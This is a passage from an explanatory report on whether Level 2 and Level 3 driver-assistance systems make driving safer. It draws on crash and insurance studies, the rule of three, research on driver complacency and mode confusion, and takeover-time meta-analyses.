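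### Insurance claims and police records

Researchers can measure safety without the maker's counts by comparing cars that have a system with similar cars that lack it. The comparison covers all driving in the equipped cars, because the researchers know which cars have the system but not whether it was on. In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which is affiliated with IIHS, made such comparisons for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017–19 and for BMWs and Minis from 2013–17. It used data from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the US and looked mainly at claims for damage to other people's property, which often follow a rear-end crash.

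Those claims do not include the type of road, so low-speed collisions in town could obscure a benefit on motorways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore studied the same cars in police records from 17 states for 2013 to 2022. She looked only at two kinds of motorway crash that Level 2 might prevent, those in which the car hit the one in front and those in which it left its lane unintentionally. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex.

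The table gives the change relative to cars without the features, as reported by IIHS (2024).

| Outcome and cars | Crash avoidance features only | With adaptive cruise control | With the Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims, Nissan | −8% | No further benefit | No further benefit |
| Property damage claims, BMW and Mini | −13% | −25% | No further benefit |
| Rear-end crashes, Nissan | −49% | −54% | −62% |
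| Lane-departure crashes, Nissan | No significant change | Not studied | −44% |
| Lane-departure crashes, BMW and Mini | No significant change | Not studied | No significant change |

The results for the Nissan crashes seem to favour Level 2, so Cicchino checked whether they differed on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers would seldom use the system there, and below 37 mph its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. If the system had been preventing crashes, the benefit should have been much smaller on those roads. It was about the same, which suggests that it came from something else about the cars or their owners.

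Headlights may explain part of the difference in crash rates, which was greatest in the dark. Nissans with the Level 2 system were more likely to have good headlights. But other IIHS research found that such headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, so they can hardly explain a 44% difference. The owners probably differed too.

The 25% fall in claims for BMWs with adaptive cruise control has a similar problem. The emergency braking in those cars used a camera as well as radar and worked over a wider range of speeds, so better braking may explain the fall.

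Cicchino concludes that there is "no convincing evidence" that Level 2 prevents crashes. She also cites a 2022 study of General Motors cars by Leslie and colleagues, which found no meaningful difference in motorway crashes between cars with and without the company's Level 2 system. These studies do not rule out an effect, however. If drivers used a system for a quarter of their motorway miles and it cut crashes by a fifth while on, the overall motorway crash rate would fall by only 5%, which such a study could easily miss. The Nissan and BMW systems are also old and required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Newer systems may prevent more crashes, or may lead drivers to pay less attention.

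HLDI's latest claims study, from March 2026, covers Mazdas from model years 2015–23. It compared six bundles of features and four stand-alone systems, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026). Claims fell by up to 39%. But most of the features warn or intervene in an emergency, as automatic braking does, so the study strengthens the case for those features but not for Level 2. Claims are also an imperfect measure of harm. The average claim became more expensive, partly because sensors cost more to replace, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026).

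The insurer Lemonade cuts its per-mile rate by about 50% while Full Self-Driving is on, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). The discount suggests that Lemonade expects the system to reduce risk, and the company could lose money if it is wrong. But a discount also attracts customers, and this one does not show how Lemonade adjusted for road type or driver.

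### What US makers must report

Since June 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required manufacturers to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers Level 2 systems as well as Levels 3 to 5, and applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It produces counts of these crashes. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), for example, reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, a monthly record.

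A count of reported crashes cannot show whether driving became more dangerous, because the reporting order does not require makers to say how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported 414 airbag crashes off highways in the first nine months of 2026, 186% more than a year earlier, and 536 on highways, 160% more. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than mileage, but some of the increase could come from the shift towards city streets, and the reports do not include the mileage needed to check.

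Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal listed other gaps in a letter to NHTSA, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). A severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have alerted the maker. Near misses go unreported. Tesla, unlike other companies, regularly withheld details of its crashes as confidential business information. NHTSA also does not require makers to have their public safety claims checked. The senators are critics of Tesla, but NHTSA itself describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies.

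The IIHS study of Level 4 cars shows how much work a fair comparison takes. Teoh and colleagues had to remove hundreds of duplicate records, along with incidents that were not real crashes or happened with the automation off. They judged only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. A 2025 change to the order brought its threshold for property damage closer to what the police record, but IIHS still considers the system inadequate for continuous monitoring. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage.

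### The rule of three and the Level 3 record

A system may have no recorded crashes because it is safe or because people have hardly used it. The rule of three puts a limit on how dangerous it could still be. Suppose crashes happen independently at a constant rate λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

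e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n kilometres without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n per kilometre. According to IT之家, Teslas in five EU countries had driven 41.9 million motorway kilometres on Full Self-Driving without a major collision by July 2026, so the upper bound is 3 ÷ 41.9 million, or about one major collision every 14 million kilometres. Tesla calls this 8.5 times safer than manual driving, but that ratio cannot be calculated from zero collisions without a further assumption.

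The rarer an event is, the farther cars must drive to measure its rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that 100 cars would have to drive a combined 275 million miles or so without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than the average US vehicle. That would take 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 mph. Milder outcomes require shorter distances, as the table shows. The table's rates for human drivers come from Goodall's freeway figures, and the last column applies the rule of three.

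| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one needed to show a rate no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 955 | 0.3 million |
| Severe or police-reportable crash | 386 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment | 29 | 10.3 million |

For Level 3 cars, neither the crash count nor the mileage is reliable. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, Espeland (2026) presented NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes reported between July 2021 and June 2025. Four of them involved an "L3 prototype", and none appears under a heading for Level 3 cars on sale to the public. But Espeland describes the analysis as covering crashes with Level 4 or 5 systems engaged, so it may have left out ordinary Level 3 cars. The lack of listed crashes is therefore weak evidence of a clean record for Mercedes, the only maker selling such cars in the US.

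Even a true count of zero crashes would mean little without the mileage, which does not seem to be public for the Honda, Mercedes or BMW systems. There also seems to be no later US count of Level 3 crashes. If Mercedes drivers had covered 500,000 miles in Level 3 without a police-reportable crash, the upper bound on their crash rate would be 600 per 100 million miles. The human rate is 386, so the system could still be considerably worse than a human driver. The human rate for freeways is only a rough guide, because the US system works only in slow, heavy traffic, where minor bumps may be common and deaths rare. In August 2025 Hua and colleagues wrote that "little is known" about how safe Level 3 systems are in real use, and that still seems right.

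### Comparing a feeling with a rate

A driver's rating of how safe she feels can't be compared directly with a crash rate, because the two have no common unit. To find out whether she feels safer than she is, researchers have to replace the rating with a measure that uses the same unit as the data on actual safety. They can do this in three ways.

One way to compare perceived safety with actual safety is to ask drivers for odds. A driver might estimate that she will need to correct her car once every 1,000 miles. If the car's records show that similar drivers had to correct it once every 200 miles, she underestimates the danger fivefold. Asking about crashes would work less well, because people are poor at judging very small probabilities and, as the Tesla figures show, the true crash rate is disputed. Corrections are frequent enough to count, although somebody must decide which ones were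 necessary.

Another way is to compare what drivers do while using the system with what the system can handle. Both can be measured in time. If a car 0.9 metres from the lane marking starts to drift at half a metre per second, it crosses the line in 1.8 seconds, so a driver who looks at her phone for three seconds will notice too late. Surveys allow a cruder comparison. Regular users of three Level 2 systems said they were more likely to do things such as eating or texting while using them, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Many People Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* (2022). All three systems needed the driver's attention to operate safely.

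Researchers can also directly check whether drivers' beliefs about a car's capabilities are correct. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Tesla vehicles. When the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, lane centring stays on in the Ford and Nissan systems, but it stops in the General Motors and Tesla systems. A driver who thinks the car is still steering when it has stopped is in danger even if she judges its crash rate accurately.

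The remaining method compares confidence with takeover performance. Before a test, a driver predicts how many seconds she will need to regain control, and the experimenter then measures the actual time. If she predicts three seconds and needs seven, she is overconfident by four. This suits Level 3, where the time a driver has to take over is also measured in seconds. But the method tests only the driver's judgement of herself. Also, a volunteer in a simulator usually expects something to go wrong, unlike a commuter reading her e-mail after months of uneventful trips.

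## Why drivers come to feel safer than they are

Months of uneventful trips can make a driver feel safer without making the car any safer. She stops expecting trouble, and her attention drifts. She may lose track of the traffic around her, or even of whether the system is on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the underlying argument decades before ordinary cars could steer themselves.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator keeps the rest, including noticing when the automation has gone wrong and taking over. She must do this without recent practice, when something unusual is happening and she needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge called this a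 task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who was already running the process by hand.

The problem gets worse as the automation improves, because the operator intervenes less often and so learns less from intervening. Bainbridge also doubted that people could handle very fast failures. If a failure would develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. A Level 2 car that suddenly steers out of its lane fails about that fast, and it relies on the driver alone to correct the error.

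### Learning from uneventful miles

Drivers judge a system mostly by what it has done while they were using it. Take an invented example in which a system fails, on average, once every 10,000 miles. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance that a driver sees none in her first 5,000 miles is

e^(−5,000/10,000) = e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61.

So 61% of drivers would have a perfect record. Repeating the calculation for a worse and a better system shows how little drivers can learn from such a record.

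| Average distance between failures | Chance of 5,000 miles without one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 0.7% |
| 10,000 miles | 61% |
| 100,000 miles | 95% |

After 5,000 miles without a failure, a driver can be fairly sure that she does not have the least reliable of the three systems. She has almost no way to tell the other two apart, although one fails ten times as often as the other. By the rule of three, she can be 95% confident only that failures occur less than once every 1,667 miles on average.

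A driver is right to trust the car more after 5,000 miles without a mistake than after 50, but she would be wrong to conclude that it no longer needs watching. Researchers call it complacency when a driver monitors the system less than it requires because she expects it to cope. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reports that experts warn complacency could make consumer systems more dangerous as they improve. Guy Mangiamele, whose firm AMCI Testing evaluates new car technology, praised Tesla's progress but said the system would eventually make a mistake, perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles. Many such mistakes do no harm, and a driver who has seen several harmless ones may stop worrying about the next.

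Trust can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with how reliable the car is. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, put 16 people in a simulated car that never made an error, though the participants did not know this. They drove through a city with construction zones along the route and could switch the automation on or off as they liked. At red lights and stop signs, they rated their trust, their mental workload and the risk of an accident. For each person, the researchers fitted an equation for trust from one second to the next:

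T(k+1) = a·T(k) + b·d(k) + c.

T is trust, k counts the seconds, and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. For each person, a sets how much of her earlier trust carries over, b sets how strongly construction affects her trust, and c sets her tendency when the road is clear. Perceived risk and workload follow equations of the same form. In the model, a person uses the automation if her trust is above her personal threshold for trust, if her perceived risk is below her threshold for risk, or if her workload is above her threshold for workload.

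For most participants, trust, perceived risk or both determined when they used the automation. Because the car was equally reliable everywhere, any effect of the construction zones on trust came from how difficult the road looked. An easy road could raise trust in the same way, even though the driver would have learned nothing about the software. However, the model fitted only some participants well, and a single drive cannot show how trust develops over months.

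### Declining vigilance

A driver who knows that the system can fail may still stop noticing what it does. Bainbridge drew on experiments, published by Norman Mackworth in 1950, showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concluded that people cannot watch for rare abnormalities, so an alarm has to do it. But somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and a Level 2 driver has the same problem whenever the system fails without warning. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down instrument readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

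The half-hour limit does not carry over directly to driving, because a road offers plenty to look at and people drive manually for hours. But a good Level 2 car seldom makes a steering or braking mistake, so a driver can look through the windscreen for an hour without once checking whether the car is doing the right thing.

Google learned early how far drivers' attention could slip when it lent employees prototypes that needed occasional human oversight and filmed their commutes. According to press reports collected in *The Handoff Problem* (2026), a blog post on Tesla and Waymo, the cameras recorded employees climbing into the back seat and out of an open window while the car was moving. Test drivers also dozed off. John Krafcik, who then ran Waymo, Google's self-driving company, called the findings "pretty scary" and said drivers had "lost contextual awareness". Google gave up on asking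 humans to take over and set out to build cars that did not need them. The reports do not give the number of employees who behaved like this, so they cannot show how common it was.

### What drivers do after a month

Field studies give better evidence of how behaviour changes with experience. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) tracked volunteers who drove on public roads for a month. Some drove a Volvo S90 that had both adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. The researchers counted a driver as disengaged if she was handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel.

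IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were at first little or no less engaged when using adaptive cruise control or Pilot Assist than when driving manually. After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to be disengaged as at the start. They were also about 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Adaptive cruise control had a smaller effect.

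A later study followed 29 people, in three groups of nine or ten, who each had a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. In one group, drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. In a companion study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. On average they responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024). IIHS president David Harkey said drivers can learn to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". They can do what the system requires without taking anything in, like Bainbridge's operators with their logs.

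The evidence on phone use is mixed. Krikorian's essay about crashing a Tesla, *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (2026), cites an IIHS study for the claim that drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month with adaptive cruise control. That is hard to reconcile with the ten-driver trial described in *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control*. The trial's overall measure of disengagement rose more with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, but the odds of handling a phone and of driving with both hands off the wheel rose in the second half of the month only during manual driving. Perhaps habits learned with the system on carried over to driving with it off. The volunteers may also have stopped caring that researchers were recording them, which would inflate any increase over the month.

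Drivers also choose when to switch a system on. Someone who wants to answer a message may turn on Pilot Assist first, when without it she might have waited for a red light or texted while steering by hand. Some of the distraction recorded with the system on might therefore have happened anyway with it off. This explains the change over the month less well, unless drivers increasingly waited to text until the system was on. If they did, they had come to regard driving with it on as safe enough for texting, which is itself a form of complacency. The size of any of these effects is very uncertain because the groups had about ten people each.

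### Losing track of the traffic

A driver can watch the road and still have a poor idea of what is happening on it. Bainbridge noted that people who run a plant by hand keep a mental picture of it, made up more of the predictions and decisions they have already made than of raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Similarly, a driver who has been steering for ten minutes may know that a van is gaining on her and that the lorry ahead keeps wandering, while a driver who has only been sitting there may have seen both vehicles without drawing any conclusions about them.

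*Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, a paper from November 2025, summarises earlier experiments on hands-off Level 2 driving. Drivers' gaze wandered more widely, and they looked less at the centre of the road and at places where danger might appear. One explanation is that drivers who are steering look where they are about to go, and they lose this guide for their gaze when the car steers for them.

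Automation can affect drivers' attention even when they keep their eyes on the road. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to avoid an obstacle. Those with automatic steering looked further ahead than those who steered themselves, but when they took over, they swerved more and came closer to a collision. They had been watching the road without taking in the information they would need to steer. The next section covers how drivers perform after a takeover request.

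None of this feels dangerous at the time, because a driver cannot sense what she has failed to notice. She may also believe that she could still drive as well as ever if she had to. Bainbridge pointed out that manual skills, particularly fine control and timing, deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one. This is probably a smaller problem for Level 2 drivers who still do much of their driving by hand than for those who rarely do.

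Raffi Krikorian had run Uber's self-driving-car division, where his team trained drivers to intervene when a test car made a mistake. He first used Tesla's Full Self-Driving mainly on highways, then began using it on residential roads too, and continued because it handled them. After three years without a problem, it was driving him and his children along a residential route in the San Francisco Bay Area that they had taken hundreds of times. During a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. Krikorian turned the wheel to take over, and within seconds the car hit a concrete wall. He had a concussion, the children were unhurt, and the car was a write-off.

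The driver had his hands on the wheel but was "monitoring instead of steering". He does not know what the system was trying to do and does not claim that it caused the crash. His intervention may have made things worse, or the collision may have been unavoidable by then. He had known about complacency and still relaxed. The Tesla drivers Nordhoff and Hagenzieker interviewed also tended to understand the limits of their systems but misuse them anyway.

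### Watching the hazard and still crashing

Drivers can be unsafe even with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag ahead, and the driver had to act to avoid hitting it.

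Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on their path and their hands on the wheel. The researchers also gave drivers explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%.

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act. Half an hour of faultless driving had led them to expect the car to deal with it. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) found that, among 76 drivers in this test, those required to keep their hands on the wheel responded no sooner. Drivers who said they had trusted the car to avoid the object reacted later than the others or not at all, and only they crashed. But they said this afterwards,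 and someone who has just hit a stationary car may find it easier to say that she trusted the system than that she froze.

On a test track, some drivers may also have assumed that the organisers would not let them hit anything solid, and others may have thought a garbage bag was not worth swerving for. On the other hand, these drivers had used the system for only half an hour, and a commuter who has had a year of faultless trips has much more reason to expect the car to brake.

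Drivers are tempted to wait because a working system and a failing one can look the same until the last moment. A car that is about to brake for an obstacle and a car that has not detected it both keep going at first. The driver has to judge when the car should normally have started braking, notice that it has not, and act in the time left. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a 2023 simulator study, found that people are generally unsuited to recognising danger by comparing what the car does with what it should do. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because automatic control in an industrial plant can hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until it is too late.

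### Not knowing which mode is on

Drivers can also mistake one operating state for another, for instance believing that the car is steering when it is not. This is called mode confusion. In a car with both Level 2 and Level 3, like the BMW, a driver might mistake Level 2 for Level 3 and read her e-mail while neither she nor the car is watching the road properly.

Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed Tesla and General Motors owners for *Design intent gets lost in translation* and found that most did not realise that steering within the lane switched off their lane centring. The General Motors system would resume only after the driver had returned to the centre and the car could detect the lane lines. So if a driver edges away from a lorry and then relaxes her grip, it is possible that neither she nor the car is steering.

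The misunderstanding is striking because everyone surveyed knew where to look for the car's status. To take part, people had to point out on a picture of a dashboard where the car shows its set speed, a detected vehicle and whether it is helping to steer. Nearly 1,500 people failed, leaving 1,260 participants. Some researchers have argued that a system that switches off completely when the driver steers should prevent mode confusion, because driver and car never share the steering. The survey gives little support to that idea, though it measured what owners believed, not how often the mistake put them in danger.

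Drivers also switch systems off by accident. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews in which one Tesla user said it was sometimes "very hard" to avoid this while confirming that their hands were on the wheel. Drivers have to turn the wheel enough for the system to detect their hands but not enough to take over from it. If they miss the sound or the change on the screen that signals the switch-off, they may believe the car is still driving.

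This may be what happened to Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers American football team. On 14 July 2026, his Tesla crossed a double yellow line in Palo Alto and hit an SUV. Later that month he took the blame, saying he had looked away to reach for his fallen phone, according to Associated Press' *49ers coach Shanahan takes blame for the crash* (2026). In August he added that the car had been on Autopilot at about 20 mph. He had a serious concussion, a broken nose, broken ribs, a broken hand and a gash that needed 40 stitches, according to TMZ's *Kyle Shanahan Says Tesla Was on Autopilot When He Crashed* (2026). The police confirmed he was at fault.

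Carscoops reports that Kyle Shanahan had wrongly assumed the system was on. But according to NBC Sports' *Kyle Shanahan says his Tesla was on autopilot before accident* (2026), he said he did not know whether Autopilot had malfunctioned or he had "knocked it off" as he turned round to find his phone, which had fallen to the back seat. This would be mode confusion only if he had knocked it off, since a malfunction would be a silent failure that he was in no position to notice. The car's data might show which happened.

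Complacency played a part either way. Shanahan had used Autopilot for nine years and said that at 20 mph he had "zero worries". He said he had looked away for only a couple of seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 18 metres in two seconds, and it needs to drift only a metre or two sideways to be in the oncoming lane, yet a glance away feels harmless because the car is moving slowly.

### Whether a better system still lowers the risk

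A driver's growing inattention might not matter much if the car improved even faster. Whether it does depends on how often the system fails and what share of those failures the driver misses. If f is the number of dangerous failures per mile and m is the share she fails to catch in time, then

crashes per mile from system failures = f × m.

In another invented example, the first version of a system fails once every 1,000 miles. Its drivers are wary and miss only 1 failure in 1,000, so they crash once every million miles. After several updates, the system fails once every 10,000 miles, but its drivers now miss 1 failure in 50. The new crash rate is

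1/10,000 × 1/50 = 1/500,000,

or one crash every 500,000 miles. The system has become ten times as reliable, and crashes have doubled because drivers miss twenty times as large a share of its failures.

Improving the system reduces these crashes if failures fall by a larger factor than the share that drivers miss rises. In the example, failures fell tenfold, so crashes would have become rarer if drivers had missed fewer than 1 in 100. Once the system fails less than once every million miles, crashes are rarer than with the first version even if drivers miss every failure. The danger is greatest before that point, when failures are too rare to keep drivers alert but still common enough that drivers need to catch them.

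The case for a more reliable system is stronger if drivers already miss many failures. Suppose they miss 28%, the share who crashed on Victor's test track while watching the object. That share can grow at most 3.6-fold, so a system that failed a quarter as often would cause fewer crashes even if its drivers missed every failure. But the 28% comes from one difficult, staged event, and drivers surely catch many slower mistakes more reliably. Nobody seems to have measured the share of failures that drivers miss in everyday driving, because the failures they catch seldom appear in public records. The field studies don't provide this figure either, since a driver who is disengaged twice as often does not necessarily miss twice as many failures.

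The formula also leaves out crashes that the system may prevent by correcting the driver's mistakes. A Level 2 car is safer than manual driving if it prevents more crashes than it adds, assuming they are equally severe. Rohullah Hashimi, an Uber driver in San Francisco who estimates that he relies on his Tesla's system about 95% of the time, said it once stopped for two pedestrians he had not seen, according to TechSpot. The car may have prevented a collision, but he might have seen them if he had been driving. His driving score in the Uber app also rose from 70% to 98% when he used the system. The app tracks behaviour such as braking and acceleration, so the score may reflect a smoother ride more than better detection of hazards.

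People who drive badly without help have the most to gain from a supervised system. NPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026) describes Joan Spalding, an 89-year-old in Colorado who barely touches the wheel or pedals of her Tesla on the steep, winding road to her house. For some older drivers, such a system could be safer than driving manually even if they caught few of its failures. But it might still be less safe than not driving at all, which may be the real alternative for some of them.

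Finally, drivers use a good system in more places. Krikorian first used Full Self-Driving on highways, where he thought it made sense, and then on residential streets. Both f and m may be higher there, because there are more pedestrians and junctions and less time to react. An update could therefore lower the crash rate on every type of road and still raise the overall rate per mile with the system on, if it led enough drivers to use the system on harder roads. Those drivers would be worse off only if they had driven the same streets more safely by hand.

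## How well drivers take back control at Level 3

A Level 3 driver's main job is to drive well after a takeover request. Researchers have tested how thousands of people respond to these requests, mostly in driving simulators. They know a good deal about how soon people start to steer or brake, but much less about how soon people understand the traffic around them.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the commuter is typing on her phone at 60 km/h when the car chimes because of roadworks ahead. She has to notice the chime, realise what it means, look up, put the phone down, take hold of the wheel and move a foot to the pedals. She also has to work out what the vehicles around her are doing, decide whether to brake or steer, and do it.

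These steps overlap. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (2023), Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues gave 30 people four requests each on public roads and found that the participants varied in the order and timing of their actions. Their responses were more closely related to where they were looking when the request came than to how many requests they had already had, presumably because someone who is already looking ahead has fewer steps left.

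The physical steps of taking back control can take longer than the mental ones. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people needed more time to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the request to take over.

Takeover time usually runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input, which many researchers define as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly she drives from then on, which researchers judge by how hard she brakes or swerves and how close she comes to a collision. A short takeover time does not show that she has understood the scene, since she can press the brake within two seconds without having seen a motorcycle beside her.

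### When a fast takeover is a bad one

*Compilation of suitable safety indicators for the evaluation of Human-Machine Interaction* (Yan, Pichen et al., 2024), written for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, combined the results of 38 papers. It compared takeovers in front of a stationary hazard, such as a broken-down car, with takeovers in response to a moving one, such as a vehicle that brakes suddenly. With a moving hazard, drivers took over slightly sooner (2.32 seconds against 2.49), but they braked harder (6.1 m/s² against 4.4) and had less time left before a collision (2.39 seconds against 3.29). The figures come from separate experiments that gave drivers different amounts of time to take over, which may explain part of the gap.

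Short time budgets have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but with dangerously sharp braking or steering.

Takeovers can also be both faster and better when the driver has less to do. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, had 30 people ride in a simulated car at 110 km/h. On the last run, two crashed vehicles blocked the lane, and the takeover request came five seconds before the car would reach them. A third of the participants could take over only with the pedals, a third only by steering and a third only by pressing a button. Takeovers were generally faster and safer with the pedals. They were slowest with the button, and the drivers using it came closest to a collision. Pressing the brake pedal ends the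 automation and slows the car, while a driver who presses a button still has to brake or steer. With only ten people per method in the emergency, the size of the difference is uncertain.

### The 2019 meta-analysis

Zhang and colleagues collected 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These supplied 520 average takeover times, each for one group of people in one situation. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures the spread between group averages, so it understates how much individual drivers differ.

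Drivers took an average of 2.14 seconds to take back control in the Level 2 studies and 2.80 seconds in those at Level 3 and above. The researchers compared conditions within individual studies to find out what lengthens this time.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
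| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver could see the request coming | −0.54 s |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, other traffic, foreseeable requests and the type of signal each rest on five or fewer studies.

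Drivers who get a longer warning take longer to take back control because they use the extra time, for instance to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, not because the warning makes them less capable. A long takeover time can therefore be a sign of care, and Zhang and colleagues advise designers not to treat a short one as a goal in itself.

Age had no consistent effect on how well drivers took back control, even in studies that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests, but they may make up for it by taking over promptly when they could have waited.

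Practice greatly shortened takeover times, and most of the studies tested the same people in several conditions. A commuter who gets a takeover request once a month is more like a participant on the first trial than on the fifth, so she would probably take longer than the published averages.

### Why the average misleads

In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) note of their own meta-analysis that the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds therefore does not show that a ten-second budget is generous. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side because nobody can take over in much less than half a second, but there is no limit to how long a person can take.

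The length of that tail matters a great deal. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles, list a 2018 experiment in which older drivers had been reading. Their takeover times averaged 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If the times followed a symmetrical bell curve, ten seconds would lie

(10 − 4.33) / 1.84 ≈ 3.1

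standard deviations above the average, and about 1 driver in 1,000 would need longer. A log-normal curve, which has a long slow tail, gives about 12 in 1,000 for the same average and standard deviation. If a fleet sent 10,000 requests a day to drivers like these, about 10 would take more than ten seconds on the first assumption and about 120 on the second. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal curve fitted their 520 averages better than a bell curve did, but no ordinary experiment is large enough to show how often individual drivers take that long.

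Factors that slow the average driver seem to slow the slowest drivers even more. In the meta-analysis, groups with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread of times (a correlation of 0.82). A handheld phone may therefore delay some drivers by well over the average of 1.33 seconds.

Average takeover times also tend to leave out people who never respond. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes an experiment that the German vehicle-inspection company ran with the Technical University of Dresden. On a test track, 49 people with no experience of Level 3 cars read or worked on e-mail in what they believed was one. A safety driver was actually steering it with a joystick. When prompted to take over, they took an average of 5.1 seconds to put their hands on the wheel. Four people, or 8%, did not try to take over.

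### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car, three on public roads and two on test tracks. Takeover times measured in simulators may be too long, because volunteers who cannot get hurt have less reason to hurry, or too short, because they expect something to happen.

The evidence from real cars is mixed. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite a 2017 comparison in which people responded faster on the road than in a simulator. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars. Those drivers were probably trained testers who were watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter using a phone would respond. Hua and colleagues, citing a 2023 study on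 real roads, report that takeovers in non-urgent situations take about 5.6 seconds on average. The urgency of the request may therefore matter more than whether the driver is on a real road or in a simulator.

In the real-traffic study by Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, all 30 participants switched the automation off within ten seconds. This is encouraging, but with a sample of 30, the failure rate could still be up to about one driver in ten by the rule of three. The participants also had only five or six minutes of automated driving before each request to take over, which left little time to become absorbed in a film.

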